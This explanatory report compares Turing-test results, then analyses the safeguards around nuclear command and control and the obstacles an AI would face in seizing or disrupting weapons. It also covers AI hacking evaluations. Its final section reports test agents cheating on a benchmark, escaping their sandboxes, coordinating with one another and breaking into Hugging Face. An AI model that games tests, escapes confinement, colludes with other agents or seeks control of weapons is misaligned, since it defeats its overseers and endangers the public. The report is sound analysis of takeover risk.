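A better prompt could remove most of these clues. All four models were also small and free for anyone to download. The largest had about 20 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the LLaMA model that passed the short test. The experiment shows that weak models with poor instructions fail in a group, but it provides little evidence about how the strongest models would do.

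### Imitating a particular person

*Who are you?* introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which a machine must pass as a particular person to people who know them, rather than as any human, as in the usual test. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with the real person and an impersonator, then must say which is which. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would immediately reveal the impersonator. When ten groups of three friends played without a machine, the judge picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing.

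The researchers then built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author. It had his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages he and others had exchanged between 2013 and 2024. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat. It sent these, along with the test scores, description and autobiography, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, which wrote the reply.

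Twenty of the author's friends took part, in ten pairs. In the first kind of game, the system and one friend both imitated the author, and the other friend judged. Judges took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds (95% interval 40% to 89%). In the second kind, the system competed against the author himself, and judges picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds (95% interval 43% to 82%). Both intervals include 50%, so the system might be as convincing as the author or clearly worse.

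The machine had an advantage because the judges did not know that an AI was playing and the author had to answer two chats at once. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. Several friends noticed that the machine overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One had called the other player incompetent and was suspicious when the machine didn't object, because the author would have.

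*Who are you?* also describes two related projects, IMPersona and the Individual Turing Test. In the latter, machine imitations of a person did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. Impersonating someone to their colleagues is therefore harder than the short test suggests, though people often receive messages from colleagues they barely know.

### Spoken conversation

Machines have done much worse at speech. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In a studio, 28 speakers from ten countries and regions recorded conversations with these systems in English or Chinese, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long. The researchers mixed these with recordings of two people talking. In an online game, 397 participants listened to the recordings and judged whether the second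 speaker was human or machine.

Listeners took the machines for humans 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They took real people for humans 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Every system failed, even though the researchers removed several clues by discarding conversations in which the machine said it was an AI, evening out the pauses between speakers, and leaving out many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems could not imitate.

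To find out why the machines failed, the researchers had people rate the conversations on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The machines came close to the human scores for logic and for remembering what someone had said. They did badly on rhythm, stress, emotion, and the small noises of speech such as "um" and breathing. They were also too flattering. For example, a system might call a plan to spend five days in Korea a "fantastic choice".

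The researchers also had speech software read out scripted two-person conversations, some based on real ones. Listeners judged these to be human 36% of the time, more often than for most of the nine systems but much less often than for real people. Even when the script was natural, listeners could often tell from the voice that a machine was speaking.

Unlike judges in the typed tests, listeners in this experiment could not ask questions, so it doesn't show how a live phone call would go. The systems also date from 2025, and speech systems have had more than a year to improve since the researchers collected these judgements. The result is therefore better evidence about the gap between speech and text at that time than about the best voices available now.

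### AI systems as judges

If machines judge better than people, a machine that fools people has passed an easy test. In 1996, the psychologist Stuart Watt proposed making the machine the judge. It would pass if it judged as well as people do, because this might show that it understood minds in a similar way. In the short-test research, the best language models and a commercial detector judged typed transcripts better than people did.

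This is a recent development. In the written-answer experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 was a worse judge than people were. When asked to pick the human answer, it did worse than chance because it took longer answers for human ones, when they usually came from the machine. GPT-5 no longer made this mistake. People still treated length as a clue, even though GPT-5's answers weren't longer than human ones. They seem to have learned to spot an earlier generation of models. People who used chatbots more often were better at picking out the machine's answer and paid more attention to clues that still worked, such as punctuation and typing errors.

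GPT-5 was less good at explaining its choices. For example, its explanations listed detail and readability as signs of a machine, but its choices showed the opposite. When a language model is used as a judge, its verdicts therefore deserve more trust than its reasons.

Li and colleagues had nine AI models that can process sound judge the recordings. On average, the models were right 45% of the time, compared with 73% for people. One version of GPT-4o labeled nearly every recording human. The researchers then trained one of the nine on the human-likeness ratings, and its accuracy rose from 42% to 96%. The recordings must have contained plenty of evidence that most listeners and most models missed.

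The wager's rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer, and the judges must meet that definition. A judge who pasted the transcript into a detector would probably be breaking the rules. A computer could therefore win the bet for Kurzweil even if ordinary software could still recognise it as a machine.

### Which versions AI has passed

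| Version | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, one human and one machine | 5 or 15 minutes | Passed, with a persona prompt |
| Kurzweil and Kapor wager | 2 hours per interview | Probably not run; no pass by 30 October 2025 |
| Typed group of four (Di Maio and colleagues) | 3 minutes | Failed, but with small models only |
| Imitating a particular person (*Who are you?*) | Up to 10 minutes | Undecided; too few games |
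| Spoken, judged from recordings (Li and colleagues) | Mostly 20 to 60 seconds | Failed by all nine systems, from 2025 |
| Spoken, with the judge asking questions | – | Not run, going by the earlier tests that Li and colleagues list |
| One language model imitating another (Mitropolsky and colleagues) | Usually 10 turns or fewer | Passed by some pairs, failed by others |
| AI as judge of typed chats (Hager and colleagues) | Transcripts of 5-minute games | Passed by the strongest models |
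| AI as judge of speech (Li and colleagues) | Mostly 20 to 60 seconds | Failed by ordinary models, passed by one with special training |

### Would a pass show intelligence?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass the Turing test with no intelligence. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, but only by looking up text, and the intelligence behind its replies would belong to the programmers. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

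The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose, very conservatively, that the judge can choose from only 1,000 sensible messages at each turn. After n turns, the machine needs 1,000ⁿ replies. A five-minute game has about eight messages. If the judge writes four of them, the machine needs 10¹² replies, which would fit on ordinary disks but which no team could write by hand. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour interview would have about 176 messages. If the judge wrote half of them, the machine would need 10²⁶⁴ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

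The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this reply in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepted that Block's machine is logically possible, but argued that any machine small enough to exist would need a more general ability to pass a long enough test. Passing would then be very strong evidence of intelligence, though not proof. This is a good reason to care about the wager, since a short test rules out much less.

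Block can answer that his machine only has to be conceivable, because his claim is about what intelligence is. But language models don't work like his machine. They are far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation, so they have to compute new replies. Critics can still doubt that this computation amounts to understanding.

Watt hoped that having a machine judge a Turing test would reveal whether it could recognise minds. But the best judge in the tests by Hager and colleagues was GPTZero, which works from the statistics of wording. They conclude that the test may not measure what Watt wanted, since software can do well without any model of a mind.

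Robert French raised a different objection in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), that the test is too narrow because it detects human experience and not intelligence in general. For instance, a judge could ask a sample of people how good an invented word would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, then ask the same question in the test and compare the answers. People answer from associations they have built up over a lifetime and cannot fully explain. A machine that had not lived a human life would give odd answers, however intelligent it was. French compared the test to one devised by islanders who have only seen seagulls fly and who say that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull, a test that a helicopter would fail.

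French predicted that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test. This now looks doubtful, because language models pick up many human associations from text, and questions about human experience were among the least useful to judges in the short tests. However, those judges made up their questions as they went along. A judge who came with survey results, as French proposed, would be harder to fool.

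His claim that failure doesn't show a lack of intelligence has held up better. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove a simple version of it. Suppose every copy of system B knows a secret password. A system that doesn't know the password will fail to imitate B, however capable it is, but could pass perfectly if it could ask for the password first. They saw a similar effect in practice. Claude could easily tell when Gemini was imitating it, but could hardly tell at all when Gemini, though no more intelligent, had been able to question a copy of Claude beforehand.

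Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the test for that reason, but he replied that this need not worry us if a machine does pass. A pass would then be some evidence that the machine thinks, even though a failure would not show that it doesn't. The remaining question is how strong that evidence is.

Mitropolsky and colleagues offer some evidence that performance in these games reflects general ability. They gave each of the nine models an overall score for how often it succeeded as an imitator and as a judge. Ranking the models by this score gives almost the same order as the Artificial Analysis index, a standard ranking based on other tests, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean identical orders). They also told the judges to ignore style in some games, and most of the results they checked stayed about the same.

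But a human Turing test scores the machine only as an imitator. On imitation alone, the correlation falls to 0.73, and DeepSeek-V3.2, sixth in the index, ranks above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is first. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator of the nine, fooling its judges 91% of the time, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time. Some of the link with general ability therefore comes from judging, which the machine doesn't do in the ordinary test.

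## How nuclear weapons are controlled and what an AI would have to get past

Launching a nuclear weapon takes the cooperation of many people, whereas a machine can pass a Turing test by convincing one judge who has nothing at stake. The launch equipment also blocks any order without the right codes. The details are secret, but the United States publishes a good deal about the general arrangement, more than most other nuclear states do.

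The United States calls this arrangement nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which the president receives warnings and directs nuclear forces. The equipment is spread across many separate systems, not a single machine that an intruder could take over. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

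*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the two principles behind NC3 as the "always/never rule". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never be usable without that order. These principles conflict because extra locks help prevent unauthorized use but could delay a real order, while extra command posts help ensure that a real order is carried out but also have to be guarded. An AI trying to seize weapons would have to defeat the "never" safeguards, while one trying to disable them would have to defeat the "always" safeguards.

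### The five functions of NC3

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, lists five functions of nuclear command and control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) defines each of them.

Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and sharing information on military forces, possible targets and events around the world. Early-warning radars and satellites provide some of this information.

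Planning means preparing options for using nuclear weapons and keeping those options up to date. Staff choose targets, match weapons to them and estimate the chance of success. The chance that a weapon arrives is the product of three probabilities: that it works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and that it gets past enemy defences. If each were 90%, the weapon would arrive about 73% of the time. Much of this work happens long before a crisis, so a president can choose from prepared options.

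Decision-making covers the review and consultation involved in deciding whether to use the weapons. Force direction means carrying out that decision, including orders to stop an operation or to disable or destroy weapons. Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces.

An intruder who interfered with one function would not automatically control the others. False data in situation monitoring might mislead a president but would not itself launch a weapon. Interference with force management might keep a missile out of service. Only force direction carries an order to fire, and most safeguards against unauthorised use protect that order or the weapon that receives it.

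### From warning to launch

The US could launch nuclear weapons in response to an incoming attack, or a president could order a launch without any warning of attack. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, notes that leaders might have only minutes to decide when an attack is incoming, but days or weeks in other crises.

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars track the missile. Staff check the data against other intelligence and with the people at the sensor sites. The Department of Defense calls for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a single fault is unlikely to produce the same false picture in both. Hays traces this guidance to two false warnings of a Soviet attack, one caused by the test scenario that entered the warning system in 1979 and the other by a failed computer chip in 1980.

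A senior officer must then judge whether the warning is real. For attacks on North America, that officer is the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command. For attacks elsewhere, it is the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on an emergency conference call.

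In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The president can ask for advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), the president doesn't need the agreement of military advisers or Congress. The advisers must pass the order on, though officers have a duty to refuse an illegal one. Nobody has tested how that duty would work during a nuclear crisis.

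The next step is authentication, which means proving that the order is genuine. The president uses personal codes to prove his or her identity to officers at a military command centre. The officers then send a coded order to the bomber, submarine or missile crews that will carry it out. The crews check it against their own codes and must not act if the codes don't match.

The final step is to carry out the order. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must agree that the order is valid and then act together. A second launch centre must normally take part. On a submarine, the captain and several members of the crew each have a separate role in the launch.

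The authentication and execution checks verify who gave the order but do little to test whether it was wise. They therefore protect much better against an AI that tries to seize control of the weapons than against one that influences the president. An AI impersonating the president would need the codes, but if it convinced the real president that an attack was under way, the president would supply them.

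### What each safeguard is for

Separation from public networks keeps out distant intruders, because an agent on the internet can't send a message directly to a launch computer that isn't connected to it. But separation can't be the only defence, because NC3 has to gather data from around the world and reach forces in remote places. The Department of Defense lists phone lines, undersea cables and commercial satellites among NC3's links, along with dedicated military ones. NC3 therefore also uses encryption devices to protect the information sent over these links.

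Crews use authentication codes to tell a real order from a forged one. Someone who managed to send a message over a military link would still need valid codes before a crew could act on it. Forging a convincing order is therefore much harder than writing convincing text, the skill the Turing test measures. A language model could learn the format and tone of military messages from examples, but not the secret codes.

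Locks on weapons protect against someone who already has the weapon. The main American type is the permissive action link, a coded device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without authorisation. Hays writes that weaknesses exposed by the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 prompted or sped up the introduction of these locks. They were designed to stop people, such as a thief or a military unit acting on its own, but they would also stop a machine that controlled a launcher without having the code.

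The rule that two people must act protects against a single person who is malicious, mistaken or unwell. Suppose that one officer in a hundred would wrongly go along with a launch. If two officers decided independently, both would do so in only one case in 10,000. Real officers are not fully independent, because they have the same training and read the same message, so a forgery that fooled one would probably fool the other. The two-person rule is therefore strong protection against a rogue officer but weaker protection against a false order, which the codes are meant to guard against.

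The Department of Defense also restricts NC3 duties to people who are trained, cleared, experienced and demonstrably reliable. This lowers the chance that an outsider, human or machine, will find someone willing to help.

### What differs in other nuclear states

Other governments publish less, and some of what outsiders know comes from former officials or foreign intelligence assessments.

Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have terminals for nuclear communications, and public accounts differ on whether one of them must take part in a launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official if it detected an attack and lost contact with the leadership.

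In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. China is thought to have kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime for decades. This was a strong physical safeguard, because an intruder who took control of a missile would have had no warhead to launch. That safeguard seems to be weakening. In 2024, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China might have placed a small number of warheads on missiles, and the US military believes that China wants to be able to launch part of its force on warning of an attack.

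The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons in France, and the prime minister decides in Britain. The British prime minister also writes sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if an attack destroys the government. India and Pakistan each have a command authority chaired by the prime minister. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un command of the country's nuclear forces, but requires an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system.

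These differences limit what we can conclude from the American evidence. An AI that could not get past American safeguards might still get past those of a state with weaker locks or fewer checks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nuclear states have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means and have no way to hold one another to it.

### More software in the system

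Hays notes that many parts of American NC3 use analog technology, which the military is only now replacing with digital equipment. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that carried messages to nuclear forces. Old equipment is hard to maintain, but it runs little software and connects to few other systems, so a remote intruder has fewer ways to attack it.

The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate that running and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. According to the Department of Defense, modern systems must be able to work on "internet-like networks". This means that the systems move data much as the internet does, not that people can reach them from the internet.

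Hays expects digital equipment to be faster and more resilient, but also to have weaknesses that the old equipment did not. The military has to trust more code and the companies that supply it. It is also becoming harder to say where the nuclear command system ends. Defence officials have discussed linking nuclear and conventional command systems more closely, and they want to use more commercial technology. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of others feed into the nuclear enterprise or could.

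Modernisation could still make seizure harder overall, since new equipment can have better encryption and intrusion detection. Nobody can settle the question from public documents. Congress takes the risk seriously enough to require a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks, and in 2021 it ordered an independent review of risks that could lead to unauthorised or accidental use of nuclear weapons.

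Nuclear command systems can use more software without using fewer people. In a policy statement attached to the 2025 defence budget law, Congress said that AI should not compromise the checking of messages from commanders or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's order. The statement sets out what the government should build, but would not itself stop an intruder. Its practical value depends on whether the new equipment still makes a launch impossible without those human actions.

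### Launching a weapon and disrupting control

On 23 October 2010, a launch centre at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with 50 Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of America's land-based nuclear missiles at the time. The Air Force blamed faulty equipment and found no sign of an attack.

During that time, the officers could not monitor or command the missiles in the usual way, but nobody else gained the ability to launch them. Even when the link is broken, a missile stays in its silo unless it receives a valid order. The United States could also command the missiles from the Navy's E-6B aircraft, which can launch Minuteman III missiles if the centres on the ground can't.

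If an AI had deliberately caused the same fault, it would have disrupted control of 50 nuclear missiles without being able to fire any of them, though journalists might still have called this a takeover.

Disruption is easier than launching because an intruder may need to break only one link to disrupt the system, but must get past every check to launch. Suppose a launch depends on five independent steps, and an intruder has a 10% chance of defeating each. The chance of defeating all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, while the chance of defeating at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. These numbers are invented, and backups such as the E-6B would lower the chance of disruption considerably, but the gap would remain large.

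Disrupting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can be dangerous even if it doesn't launch a weapon. A government that lost contact with its missiles during a crisis might think an enemy was preparing to strike. American defence officials have said an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Causing a false alarm would also require less of an intruder than launching a weapon, since it needs no launch codes. In 1979 and 1980, accidental false alarms put American nuclear forces on higher alert. But a false alarm would still have to hold up when data from different sensors were compared and the warning staff assessed it. The president would then have to believe it and choose to respond with nuclear weapons. The intruder would have no control over that choice or the targets.

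### What RAND's extinction study found

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, found extinction by nuclear weapons implausible, but that finding does not rule out an AI seizing them.

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described its method in Scientific American. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

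The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

They thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

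The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three ways the researchers considered that AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could deliberately put AI into its chain of decisions. An AI could deceive leaders with misleading messages about an adversary or false technical data. An AI could also take control without authorisation. The researchers imagined this happening in a future when safeguards were weak, most likely through computer connections instead of physical ones.

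The finding about extinction rests on the limits of the weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and resulting cold would probably leave some people alive. People are too spread out to target directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. This argument assumes the AI has already seized every weapon, so it isn't evidence of how hard it would be to seize one.

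The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI with control over humanity could order some people to kill others, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a fair challenge to the claim that survivors would be safe. But it assumes the AI has already taken control, so the disagreement is about what would happen after that.

Two of the requirements on RAND's list apply to causing extinction but not to seizing a weapon. An AI would not need to aim at extinction, since any goal that led it to seek control of a weapon would be enough, including carrying out a person's order. It also would not need to survive without human maintainers, because a launch could be over before power stations and data centres began to fail. It would still need to control physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and stay hidden.

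### Four obstacles to seizure

An AI would first have to break into protected networks. It would need to reach systems that are separate from the public internet, get past their encryption and avoid the staff who watch for intruders. Tests of AI hacking skill are directly relevant here, but an AI that got in would still need a valid order.

The second obstacle is the people with authority, the presidents, commanders and crews who hold the codes and take the actions that a launch requires. An AI would have to deceive them, recruit them or otherwise obtain their authority. Passing as human in a short chat is only slightly relevant, because these people check codes and follow fixed procedures instead of judging whether a message sounds human.

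The third obstacle is the length of the operation. An AI would probably have to learn how a secret system works, gain access and avoid detection, with no person to correct its mistakes. It could not practise on the real system without risking discovery, and the defenders could change codes or equipment while it worked.

The fourth barrier is physical hardware. Missiles sit in sealed silos or in submarines at sea, and some steps in a launch require a person's hands. To turn a key, software would need a person to do it or a machine that can produce the same effect, and the designers of launch systems try to keep any such machine out of an intruder's reach.

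Getting past one obstacle might make another easier for an AI. For example, if an insider let it into a network, it would not have to break in. But no amount of hacking skill would by itself get it past a procedure that requires several people to act. Based on what the United States has published, the people and the hardware look harder to bypass than the networks.

| Obstacle | Launching a weapon | Disrupting control | Causing a false alarm |
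|---|---|---|---|
| Protected networks | Get in and send an order that passes every check | Interrupt communication, including the backups | Produce a warning that different sensors seem to confirm |
| People with authority | Obtain a valid order and the cooperation of crews | Nobody has to agree | Convince warning staff, then the president |
| Long unaided operation | Probably needed | May be shorter | May be shorter |
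| Physical hardware | Locks, launch equipment and missiles must all respond | Some equipment must stop working | No weapon has to respond |

The same obstacles protect other weapons, but usually less well. Drones and air-defence batteries do not need an order from a president, and many have no equivalent of a permissive action link. An AI that could not launch a nuclear missile might therefore still take control of a conventional weapon.

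## Breaking into protected computer networks

AI agents have made clearer progress on breaking into protected networks than on the other three obstacles to seizing a weapon. Agents can take over small, undefended networks without help, and in July 2026 a large group of them broke into a real company that nobody had asked them to attack. There is no public evidence that an agent has gotten into a nuclear command network, and the targets agents have broken into were much easier to reach.

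### The 32-step test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. An agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

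A model needs a high success rate on each step to finish 32 in a row. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that finishes 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and one that finishes 60% of the time would succeed at each step about 98% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often retry, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the number of complete takeovers.

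Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, 3 or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, 3 or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 26% to 88%.

These intervals overlap, so the newer Mythos Preview might be no better on this range than the older one. If the two were equally good and finished nine attempts between them, a gap this wide would appear about 37% of the time.

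A single complete takeover of a network is enough to show that a model can do it. An attacker who can retry unnoticed doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens could probably do better.

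The range is easier than a real network in other ways. AISI says that it has no active defenders, lacks common defensive tools, and doesn't penalise an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A military network would have a barrier at the edge and people watching inside.

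### Industrial control systems

There is no public test range for weapons hardware. The closest stand-in is an industrial control system, a computer system that runs pumps, valves and motors in factories and power stations. Like the electronics in a missile launcher, it turns commands into physical movement.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on such a system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the machinery, so the failure was little evidence of how it would handle the machinery. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement than the change from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones.

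An agent can therefore get from an initial foothold to simulated machinery when nobody is defending it. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a recent attack on a real utility, in which intruders used AI to look for routes from the business network to the systems that run the utility's equipment. The security company Dragos said the attempt on those systems failed and that it found no evidence that the intruders had compromised them.

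An attacker who gets into a control system also has to know what to do with it. In Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy." Few attackers reach the machinery, and those who do differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it.

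In one campaign, which included an attack on a food plant, the attacker changed the credentials of a central controller and locked the operators out. The lockout disrupted the operators' control, as did the loss of contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming in 2010. Making a machine carry out a chosen action takes more knowledge of the machine than disrupting it does. A language model may have learned a good deal about common industrial controllers from published manuals, but much less about launch equipment, because its manuals are mostly secret.

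### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also measures a model's time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The tasks test separate skills, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, a rate that multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

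AISI doesn't know whether those two models mark a faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tests have become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of hacking tests. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but it gives little reason to think the danger is small, since it means two companies have built models with similar skills.

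In July 2026, AISI found that an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. People who run such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, so a company's restrictions on its best model give defenders only a few months to prepare.

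### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI rates its models' most dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. The second-highest level for hacking, High, covers models that can break into well-defended systems remotely through unknown flaws, or that can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many real-world critical systems that are "hardened", meaning they have extra protections. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

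In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it concluded that Astra was its first model to do so.

The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests on widely used software. Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools. They supervised the work but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

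Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. To use this second attack, someone would need to have access to the computer already.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results from outside tests. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Because that group is so small, though, a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

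Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's, but they tested Astra on different targets. OpenAI has not named its targets because the flaws may not have been fixed yet. Astra also had more help in OpenAI's tests, including web access and up to 64 helper agents. The two results are hard to compare without a shared definition of "hardened", but both are evidence that Astra can find serious unknown flaws in software that many organisations rely on.

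Irregular's result on avoiding detection matters more for military networks than the company's summary suggests. Astra succeeded at these tasks 52% of the time, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 51%. Astra was much better at breaking in but about the same at hiding, and an intruder needs both skills in a network that is staffed around the clock.

Keeping source code secret may not protect a system much. On a test in which models had to work out how programs function without seeing the code, Astra solved 99% of 262 cases within four attempts, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would still need a copy of the program, and launch software, unlike a web browser, is not free to download.

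The "Critical" level therefore describes a model's ability to attack software, and a model can reach it without being able to break into every important system. OpenAI lists the catastrophes it considered when planning Astra's safeguards: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance. The list doesn't mention seizing weapons.

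### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of those skills. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. Instead, they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online.

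According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might have them.

Most of the agents had already found a way to get the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack had no effect on their scores.

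The sandboxes had one deliberate opening. Agents could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet. The agents broke into the server in June and overloaded it so badly that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and tightened its security, but by 8 July agents had found another previously unknown flaw and were online again. They also used the server as a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work.

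On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected group of servers.

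METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test, and that they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

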